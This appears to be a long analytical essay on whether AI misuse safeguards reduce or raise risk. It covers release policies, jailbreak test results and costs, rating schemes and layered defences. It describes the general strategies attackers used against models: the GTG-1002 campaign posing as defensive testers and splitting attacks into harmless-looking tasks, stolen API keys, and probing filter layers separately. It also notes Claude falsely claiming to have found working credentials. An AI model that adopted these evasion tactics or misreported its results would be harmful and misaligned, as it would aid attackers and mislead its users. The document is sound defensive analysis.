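The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the case where another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that kind of ability, on three conditions:

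- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI was still citing this text when it announced Astra's release. It had put the clause more bluntly in its April 2025 post introducing the framework, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

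The clause is easier to defend than it sounds, because a rival's release can reduce the risk that OpenAI's own model adds. Suppose that model would add 10 units of risk without safeguards, and safeguards that remove 90 per cent of the risk leave 1 unit. A rival then releases a similar model with almost no protection. Most attackers can now use the rival's model, so OpenAI's would add only 2 units even without safeguards. Safeguards that remove 60 per cent of that risk would leave 0.8 units, less than the 1 unit OpenAI accepted before.

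But keeping the stronger safeguards would have left only 0.2 units, so loosening them adds 0.6 units. OpenAI decides for itself whether that increase is meaningful. The third condition does not help much, because being more protective than a developer with almost no safeguards is easy. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI justified the release by citing the strength of its safeguards and did not invoke the clause.

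Clauses like this raise p0 mainly when a rival has already released a similar model, which is also when another release adds the least risk. A developer well ahead of its rivals is freer to withhold its model and has more reason to, because attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. Safeguards are therefore most likely to backfire at the leading company, where backfiring would also do the most harm.

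Other developers have shown less restraint than Anthropic and OpenAI. Adler notes that some had released leading models without publishing any dangerous-capability tests alongside them. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with weights anyone could download. Anthropic tested it and found few if any guardrails against help with biological weapons, though Adler points out that Anthropic benefits from such a finding. The model was not yet very capable in that field, so its release does not show that DeepSeek would release a model it knew to be dangerous.

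xAI came closer to that with Grok 4, which was already on sale when the company announced its dangerous ability. A developer like that would probably release with or without good safeguards, so better ones would almost certainly reduce risk.

### The dispute over RLHF

AI safety researchers had a similar argument earlier about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made products like ChatGPT fit to release, or whether companies would have released them anyway. RLHF trains models on people's preferences, and developers also use it to teach models to refuse requests. Researchers concerned about safety did much of the early work on it. OpenAI then used it in ChatGPT, whose success set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

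Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended that work as a first step towards harder safety problems. He answered the charge that it had made AI more profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer, with several arguments:

- Developers could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, or with cruder tricks.
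- As RLHF became more valuable, somebody else was increasingly certain to develop it.
- Avoiding it would have made people underestimate what AI could do, so progress would have come more suddenly later.

He guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

One critic replying to the post found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic considered RLHF almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of investment. The critic also argued that the work had not been inevitable, since Anthropic was the only other leading lab to have built its own RLHF system, and many of the same people worked there. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, and that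 ChatGPT was free and easy to use at a time when the public had not noticed how good these models had become. He thought the effect would have been much the same if OpenAI had trained it on good sample conversations instead of using RLHF.

Christiano and the critic came closer to agreement once they had settled what they were counting. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion. He estimated that its release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic's estimate was closer to eight to sixteen weeks. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the effect of RLHF alone would be smaller.

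Another participant's point is more relevant to misuse safeguards. They suggested that RLHF might have little effect on a model's good answers but a larger effect on how often it gives bad ones, and that companies might decide whether to launch largely on the bad ones. If so, a technique can strongly influence release decisions even when it barely changes scores on tests of ordinary performance.

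The critic later pointed to Sydney, the erratic chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, as a test. Some participants believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic argued that the result was too unruly to be a viable product. Others blamed poor training, since earlier models without RLHF had not shown the same faults. Nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained Sydney. If Microsoft did skip RLHF, that did not stop it from releasing the chatbot, which suggests a high p0, though it may have made the product hard to keep on the market.

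RLHF is an imperfect comparison for misuse safeguards because it also makes a model more helpful. Companies would have wanted it even if they cared nothing for safety, which supports Christiano's claim that somebody would have developed it. The same claim is weaker for a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens, because it gives most customers nothing they want. But customers would also buy the model without the classifier. Only a company's own caution, its rules, and its fear of the government or a scandal keep it from releasing the model unguarded. Those differ far more between companies than the desire to sell a useful product does.

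### Never, later or only for some

Whether withholding a model is a realistic alternative depends on how long and how completely a developer would have to withhold it. No developer in the cases above permanently decided against releasing a model because people might misuse it. The public record probably misses some cases, because companies don't have to announce models they keep to themselves. Adler mentions rumours that OpenAI had something like its o1 model for months before releasing it. But a developer may keep quiet about a model for ordinary commercial reasons, and OpenAI did eventually put o1 on sale.

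Delay is much better documented, and its effect on the argument depends on its length. The reasoning in the ten-month Mythos Preview example also applies to other delays. If the added risk is the same every month for a year and then disappears as rivals catch up, safeguards that allow an immediate release raise total risk only when the share of risk they remove, e, is smaller than the share of the year the developer would have waited.

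| How long the developer would have waited | Safeguards raise total risk if they remove less than |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 8% |
| 9 weeks | 17% |
| 6 months | 50% |
| The whole year | 100% |

Even poor safeguards reduced risk if Anthropic and OpenAI would otherwise have released their models unguarded after equally short waits. But Anthropic ended its nine-week wait, and OpenAI its four-week wait, because new safeguards were ready. Without them, both companies might have waited much longer. Of these models, only GPT-2 was released after a wait in which its developer built no safeguards, and by then there was less reason to fear it.

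Limited release is the most realistic way for a developer to delay general release. It brings in some money, gives defenders a head start and lets the developer see how people use the model. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with about 200 organisations and could probably have kept access limited for months. Techzine reports that OpenAI also chose a staggered release for its GPT-5.6 models, apparently because the suspension of Fable 5 had alarmed it. Commercial pressure would still grow, especially once rivals began selling similar models to the general public.

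OpenAI's restriction on Astra's cyber functions offers less protection than a limited release of the whole model. Ordinary customers also use Astra, and safeguards keep them from the functions reserved for testers. A good enough jailbreak might give them access to those functions, whereas jailbreaking Opus 4.6 in April 2026 gave members of the public no access to Mythos Preview.

Nobody can measure p0 directly, but the record supports rough guesses. If Anthropic or OpenAI considered its own model dangerous, the chance that it would release the model generally without safeguards on the planned launch date looks low, perhaps under 10 per cent. The chance that it would do so at some point in the following year is much higher, and anything from a quarter to three quarters seems defensible. For a developer such as xAI in 2025, p0 was probably close to 1 from the start.

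Suppose safeguards make a model's release certain. By the break-even condition, they must remove at least 95 per cent of the added risk if the chance that the developer would have released the model without them (p0) is 5 per cent, but only half if that chance is 50 per cent. A p0 of 5 per cent fits the weeks around a launch and 50 per cent fits a longer period, so people considering different periods can disagree about whether the safeguards on the same release did harm.

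## How hard the safeguards are to break

Whether safeguards backfire depends partly on e, the share of the added risk that they remove. Nobody has measured e directly, but testers can measure how much time or money it takes to break a model's safeguards, which gives a rough idea of e. Safeguards that anyone can break in ten minutes can't remove much of the risk, while those that take experts months to break might remove most of it.

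### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, that it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. It has studied more than 30 leading models since November 2023, but it may not have tried to jailbreak all of them.

In two of its tests, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make a leading model answer requests about biological misuse. The two models came out six months apart. Finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first model, because a publicly known technique worked. It took more than seven hours for the second, and the expert had to invent a new technique. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

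The UK government called this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". But two tests are weak evidence of a trend, and AISI does not name the models, which may come from different companies. The starting figure was also very low, and seven hours is still only a day's work for one specialist, although AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

Xander Davies, whose team at AISI does this testing, gave more jailbreaking times in *State of Jailbreaks*. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Among recent models from different companies, some took about half an hour and others about five hours. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", and it depends heavily on who is doing the jailbreaking.

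Tests in 2026 focused on cyber attacks. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including tasks where the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

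OpenAI tried harder with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a new two-stage filter much like the one around Fable 5. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a common AI chip.

AISI nevertheless found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing attack code. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks that AISI reported, but since every round produced at least one, another round might well have produced more.

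### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI published results for named models, so readers can compare companies. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, it tested four leading models in July 2026 with attacks it built from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. It ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyber attacks. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one field.

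| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert-guided attacks were therefore universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it cost $24 to find one for cyber attacks alone. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) also reports "tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks" in two of four frontier models. This appears to be the same test, since Gleave heads FAR.AI.

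These costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so someone without it would pay more. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure is a statistical lower bound, because FAR.AI never found a universal jailbreak for either. A $14,000 cost would deter most people who want to cause trouble, but a criminal gang or a well-funded terrorist group could afford it.

### What a success rate leaves out

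Researchers often summarise such tests as a success rate, the percentage of attacks or harmful requests that get past the safeguards. A post on ICLR Blogposts, a site connected with a machine-learning conference, criticises academics for competing for slightly higher rates against models already known to be vulnerable. An attack that does 5 per cent better than the last one may reveal nothing new about how safeguards fail.

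Finding a successful attack can also take little effort even when most attempts fail. Fewer than 2 per cent of the random attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro were universal jailbreaks, but an attacker can automate the search and discard the failures, so finding one cost only about $278.

The range of requests a jailbreak works on also matters, because serious misuse usually takes more than one answer. OpenAI says that an attacker needs dozens to hundreds of turns to get meaningful help with a cyber attack, so it worries more about universal jailbreaks than about ones that work on a single task. It argues that if each turn needed a separate jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker would rise exponentially.

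Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and a jailbreak has a 90 per cent chance of working at each. If a single refusal ended the attempt, the attacker would succeed only about once in 200 tries, and the odds would fall quickly for longer attacks. But if the attacker could repeat a refused step until it worked, the whole attack would take only about 56 requests on average. OpenAI's argument about costs therefore depends on whether a refusal really delays the attacker, which can't be determined from the 90 per cent figure alone.

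The attacker also needs correct answers. It is hard to test directly whether answers are correct, because few people can safely check whether instructions for a weapon would work. *The Jailbreak Tax*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as maths and biology. The study then used eight jailbreaks to make the models answer anyway and measured their accuracy on five sets of questions.

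All the jailbreaks got the models to answer maths questions they would otherwise have refused, but accuracy fell by up to 92 per cent. The researchers named this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. With a relative drop that large, a model that normally solved 90 problems out of 100 would solve about seven. Someone who counted only refusals would still have called the jailbreak a complete success.

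Experts seem able to jailbreak newer models while avoiding most of the loss in performance that jailbreaks can cause. The UK AI Security Institute says its universal jailbreaks produce answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Penligent reports that the jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol also appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of hacking ability.

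Neither result comes from the 2025 study's controlled design. Some of AISI's comparisons also select for quality, because they measure how long an expert takes to get a jailbreak that gives accurate answers. Someone who copies a technique from the internet may still get much worse answers. If so, safeguards protect against amateurs better than success rates suggest, but do little to reduce the quality of the answers specialists get.

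### Rating a jailbreak

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework that takes effort, breadth and usefulness into account. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes its four scores, each from 0 to 3:

- Capability gain is 0 if the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools and models, and 3 if it makes the model about as useful to an attacker as it would be without safeguards.
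- Capability scope is 0 if the jailbreak works for only one action or target, and 3 if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack without a redesign.
- Ease of deployment is 0 if a highly skilled person has to steer the model, and 3 if a novice can launch an automated attack with little effort.
- Ease of discovery is 0 if finding the jailbreak takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special equipment, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

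Capability gain and scope measure severity, while the two kinds of ease measure likelihood. The scores add up to a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain counts the most and sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rest.

Suppose a security team spends two months and a large computing budget jailbreaking a leading model. The model can now find unknown flaws in office software as well as it could without safeguards, and no other available tool can match it. The jailbreak works on many programs but doesn't help with other kinds of attack, and an expert has to guide the model throughout. The table gives plausible scores for this jailbreak and two later stages.

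| Score | The team keeps the jailbreak secret | Someone posts an automated version online | Free tools can find the same flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Simple total | 5 | 11 | 8 |

Capability gain needs extra weight because simply adding the scores would rate the jailbreak as more serious when free tools can do the same job than when it was secret and gave its owners a unique ability. If capability gain caps the rating, the rating falls to the bottom once the free tools arrive. Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July, with a draft rule that scoring stops as soon as capability gain is zero. Anthropic also lowers the capability score if an expert has to pick out the useful answers from many bad ones, which is one way to allow for the jailbreak tax.

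Rating jailbreaks against existing tools fits the argument about releases, since premise 4 also concerns what a release adds. But if each new jailbreak goes only slightly beyond the tools before it, every one may get a low rating even though attackers end up with far more help than they started with.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade the jailbreaks reported to them, often by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to play down the results. A common scale would make the grades easier to challenge, but outsiders would still need to see the evidence. Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons must sign non-disclosure agreements. The Forum is taking comments on its draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

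### When testers find nothing

A failed attempt to jailbreak a model shows only that those testers could not break its safeguards with the methods and time they had. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI had found several before the model's launch. FAR.AI also found none for GPT-5.5, whose safeguards AISI had broken in six hours.

The results are consistent because OpenAI had changed its safeguards after AISI's tests, and FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which a real attacker could use. Anthropic's contests likewise produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but AISI made progress against the model within hours.

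Even among the kinds of attack FAR.AI used, its tests could have missed many jailbreaks. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such attacks would work. But FAR.AI's techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks, so if the 1,000 were a fair sample, as many as 300,000 of those combinations could be universal jailbreaks. The 500 expert-guided attacks also failed, which makes such a large number less plausible but can't show that there are none.

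Outside testers also work under limits that attackers don't face. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, and that their access is often shared and strictly limited. Companies grant this access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". An attacker can keep working on a model for months after release.

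More time seems to help attackers. Late in 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Expert tests can also exaggerate the danger. By December 2025, AISI's team had spent two years attacking models, often in partnership with the companies that made them. Few criminals have that experience, and criminals risk arrest if a company notices what they are doing. AISI's successes show that determined specialists can break the safeguards, but not how many people with harmful plans could.

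### What makes safeguards stronger

AISI found only a weak relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists jailbreaks. Davies says that when he entered the field, some people expected models to become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more intelligent. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition that it ran with Gray Swan. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

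A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the system monitoring it can't interpret everything the model can. AISI attributes the improvement in safeguards mainly to the effort and money that companies spend on building and testing them. The best evidence may be that AISI's experts took five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests. Companies had put more work into protecting against biological misuse. Part of the gap may also exist because, as AISI notes, a subject with fewer harmless uses is easier to block without annoying customers.

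OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol fit the same pattern. Without the extra safeguards around it, the model resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, though OpenAI warned that its jailbreak results were only a rough guide. The model refused the most serious biological requests slightly less reliably, with 94.3 per cent of its answers judged safe, compared with 95.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI also reported that the new model's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and it credited the improvement in safety largely to added layers of protection.

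In FAR.AI's comparison of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, expert-guided attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3. xAI may have worked specifically on biology, but FAR.AI's results cannot show why that field improved.

None of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment, and companies that spend heavily on safeguards may also have more experienced staff or more cautious managers. Still, FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against in their products. It attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment.

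Some companies have been slow to use free help. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with evidence that it could produce step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

If stronger safeguards come from investment, a developer that delays a release can use the time to raise e. But it cannot expect the protection to last without further work. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks, and he thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it". An estimate of e made at launch may therefore be too high a few months later, even if the company changes nothing.

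In FAR.AI's test, Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest safeguards and xAI had the weakest. Anthropic and OpenAI are also more likely to withhold a dangerous model, while xAI would probably have released its model anyway. The backfire argument therefore applies mainly to the best-protected models.

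## What layered defences prevent when one layer fails

A tester who finds a jailbreak has got past a developer's defences for one session. Someone who wants to steal from a company's network or make a pathogen usually needs help for days or months, while the developer looks for signs of misuse, closes accounts and retrains its filters. The removed share, e, depends on how many attackers keep getting help for long enough to do the harm they planned, so it can be high even if every layer can be broken.

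### From the first request to the harm

The best-documented attack on a full set of layers is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

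The operators first had to get Claude to cooperate, so they claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told it that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while the humans mainly approved the important steps.

At the operation's peak, the group's software sent thousands of requests, several a second, and Anthropic says this sustained activity eventually led it to detect the campaign. By the time Anthropic shut the campaign down, the group had broken into a handful of its targets. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, warning victims and working with the authorities. It then improved its cyber classifiers.

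The outer layers ended this campaign but acted too late to protect some victims. Nobody knows how many of the other targets the group would have broken into if it had kept its accounts. The group also had difficulties unrelated to safeguards, because Claude sometimes claimed to have found login details that didn't work.

Later cases give a better idea of what each layer costs an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026:

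- **Refusals** cost rewording and time. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian attacker who was building spying software. The safeguards worked less consistently when the attacker broke the work into pieces and spread them over smaller sessions.
- **Classifiers** can force an attacker onto a weaker model. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers blocked the work on stronger models. Anthropic thinks the researcher got limited help, mostly of a clerical kind.
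- **Monitoring and bans** cost new accounts and identities. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists hidden access to American models. The operator was back within days.
- **Patches** force attackers to search again. As Anthropic improved its protection against distillation, one AI lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which still worked.
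- **Reports to the authorities** add a risk of arrest and warn victims. They probably deter an individual in a country with effective police more than a government's own hackers.

Anthropic's biology cases show how people get around the layers. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in them meant harm, so the cases don't measure how many biological attacks the layers stopped.

A ban can also come too late. One Claude user built a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service that ran on local models, so closing the account stopped further engineering work but left the platform running. Other users avoid risking their own accounts by working through someone else's. A lone hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The requests blended in with those of the keys' real owners.

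### Independent and correlated layers

Suppose refusal training, a classifier that reads requests and a classifier that reads answers each miss 20 per cent of harmful exchanges. If their mistakes are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, get through all three. But if any technique that defeats refusal training also defeats the request classifier, those two layers work as one, and 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, get through. If the same techniques defeat all three layers, 20 per cent get through, the same as with a single layer.

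Such overlaps are likely. A developer may build its classifiers from language models similar to the one they protect, and train them on similar examples using the same definition of harm. If the model mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, the classifier is then likely to make the same mistake. Both also read the same text, so an attacker who hides the purpose of a request hides it from both. Dividing an attack into harmless-looking tasks, as GTG-1002 did, can defeat any layer that judges each request separately.

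Even layers that make different mistakes give less protection against an attacker who can study them separately. The attacker finds wording that gets past each layer, then combines the results in one request. This is easier if the system reveals which layer blocked each attempt.

Differences in attackers' skill also make layers fail together. Suppose one attacker in ten is an expert who beats each layer 90 per cent of the time, while the others beat each layer about 12 per cent of the time. Each layer still misses 20 per cent of attacks on average. But about 7.5 per cent of attacks get past all three layers, more than nine times the figure for identical attackers, and experts carry out almost all of these successful attacks.

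A tester can measure how often layers fail together by running the same attacks against each layer alone and then against the whole system. If two layers each missed 20 per cent of attacks, the pair would miss 4 per cent if they failed independently. If the pair missed 15 per cent, most attacks that got past one layer would also get past the other. Developers mostly publish results for the whole system or for one layer, so outsiders can rarely make this comparison for a leading model. Real attacks suggest that layers that read single requests often fail together, but they don't show exactly how often.

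Layers that use different kinds of evidence should be less likely to miss the same misuse. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 from its sustained activity, which innocent wording could not hide. Account checks use evidence from outside the conversation, such as identity documents.

But these layers also share a weakness. Resellers open accounts under false names, route traffic through other countries and mix many customers' requests, which makes it harder to check identities, enforce bans and spot patterns. The platform for virologists also used a service under which no one kept the contents of its requests, so Anthropic had less to monitor. Even so, one layer helped another when a classifier block led Anthropic to investigate and find the platform.

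Bans matter most when attackers can retry. With a 0.8 per cent chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 55 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure carries a 5 per cent risk of a ban that ends the attack, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 14 per cent. If attackers can open new accounts, they succeed after six bans on average, so the protection depends on how much time and money each new account takes.

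### From red-team hours to attacks per year

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, offers a way to turn such costs into an estimate of risk. The method covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. It works as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
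2. A red team tries to get useful answers, and the developer records how long each member takes.
3. The developer adds the time that bans would have cost. It doesn't actually ban red-team members, but tells them when it would have done so. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open another account.
4. Experts estimate how many novices try each year, how long they keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, both without the model and with an unguarded version.
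5. The developer uses the red team's times to work out how much longer novices would need with the guarded model.

Suppose a red-team member gets ten useful answers in one day but would have been banned twice. If replacing an account takes three days, the developer counts seven days, one for the work and three for each ban.

The calculation assumes that safeguards change only how long the work takes. A novice who spends w days working with the guarded model and v days evading its safeguards has the same chance of success as one who spends w days with the unguarded model:

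p_guarded(w + v) = p_unguarded(w)

Suppose 100 novices try each year, and each day of useful work with the guarded model requires two more days of jailbreaking and replacing accounts. Three months of effort then achieves what one month would with an unguarded model. The figures in the table are invented.

| How long the novice keeps trying | Novices per year | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the unguarded model | Chance with the guarded model |
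|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 1% | 20% | 6% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.9 |

The unguarded model adds 4 successes a year and the guarded model adds 0.8, so the safeguards prevent 80 per cent of the added successes (e = 80 per cent). Every novice in this example can break the safeguards, but doing so takes so long that most give up or run out of time. This delay is the best argument for layered defences. Multiplying the added successes by the expected damage from each would give the added yearly harm.

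Clymer and colleagues also use the method to check whether their example developer's one-month deadline for correcting a release is short enough. In their simulation it is. After a universal jailbreak appears, risk takes three months to pass the threshold because novices still have to do the rest of the work.

With the figures above, suppose the developer tolerates 2 added successes a year, and that after a jailbreak the yearly rate rises from 0.8 by 0.4 each month. The rate reaches 2 after three months. If the developer notices the jailbreak at once and takes a month to respond, the rate rises only to 1.2. If the jailbreak stays secret for four months and the response then takes a month, the rate reaches 2.8.

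A patch is much more likely to come in time to stop a biological weapon than a cyber attack. Anthropic's report on misuse describes a case in which suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment, went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. Even a patch the next day would have come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem, and say their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can do significant damage.

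They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Some of its assumptions are cautious. For example, the red team should be more skilled than the average novice and can attempt the easiest requests first. Other assumptions could understate the risk. The model assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, but a well-publicised jailbreak might encourage more people to try. It also treats attempts as independent, although one published jailbreak can help many attackers at once. The result is mainly useful for showing which inputs matter most, and a developer should not treat it as a forecast.

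### Who gets through

A single value of e hides large differences between attackers. No one has measured e for each group, but the costs described above support rough guesses.

| Attacker | How much the layers hold them back | Rough guess at e |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users | Refusals and filters make most of them give up | Over 95% |
| Determined individuals | They can find jailbreaks, but lose weeks and risk arrest | 60 to 90% |
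| Criminal groups | They can hire experts and buy stolen keys, but bans raise their costs | 20 to 60% |
| States | They have experts, time and little fear of arrest | 0 to 30% |

The ranges overlap because one person, such as the hacktivist with stolen keys, can do as much damage as a group. The ranges are also guesses about a well-protected model.

As with Fable 5, the overall value depends on each group's share of the added risk. Casual users may be most of the people the safeguards stop, but few of them would have carried out an attack, so counting blocked requests tends to exaggerate e.

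The developers' warnings about biology in Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* were about extremists, not states. If determined individuals account for 70 per cent of the added risk (with e at 80 per cent), criminal or terrorist groups for 15 per cent (e at 40), states for 10 per cent (e at 10) and casual users for 5 per cent (e at 98), the overall value of e is about 68 per cent.

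Organised attackers probably account for more of the risk in cyber attacks than in biological ones. If criminal groups account for half of the added risk, states for 30 per cent, individuals for 15 and casual users for 5, the same safeguards remove only about 40 per cent of it. By the break-even condition, safeguards that make release certain would then backfire if p0 was below 60 per cent, compared with 32 per cent in the biology example. Organised attackers could also come to account for more of the biological risk as models begin to help well-funded teams design new weapons.

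### What banned accounts can prove

Developers often point to the attackers they have caught. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Anthropic's summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 560 of them used AI for tasks such as writing malware. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, which is a strong sign of a dangerous attacker.

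These bans show that people try to misuse the models and that Anthropic finds some of them, but not how early it finds them. The median account used AI for 16 different attack techniques, which suggests that many attackers had received a lot of help before Anthropic found them.

The 832 accounts were also not a random sample, because Guru and colleagues chose only banned accounts with enough detail to classify the attackers' methods. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. They think attackers are becoming more dangerous, but accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

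Larger counts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, for violations of all kinds (Anthropic, 2026). That number could rise because Anthropic is stopping more people or because the same people keep opening new accounts and getting banned again.

To estimate e from such records, we would also need to know how many attackers the company missed. We can estimate this by comparing two separate means of detection. Suppose classifiers find 400 attackers, outside tips identify 100, and 40 appear on both lists. The classifiers found 40 per cent of the attackers identified by tips, so if the two methods are independent, there were about 1,000 attackers altogether and the company missed about 540. But the real number is probably higher, because skilled attackers may avoid both methods, which also makes layered defences weaker.

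The threat reports come from Anthropic, which benefits from looking vigilant. They are more credible where they reveal failures, such as the banned operator who returned within days. Apart from one distillation campaign, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models, which suggests that the strongest safeguards may be working. But by the end of August, Fable 5 had been public for only about nine weeks, and the best attackers are the least likely to appear in such a report.

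### If one success is enough

Reducing the number of successful attacks may seem pointless if a single success could kill millions of people. On this view, layered defences only postpone the disaster, because an attacker can fail many times and still needs only one success.

Safeguards can still change the chance that a catastrophe happens at all, though the objection has some force. Suppose 100 people try to cause a catastrophe in a given period, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. If safeguards cut each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 10 per cent.

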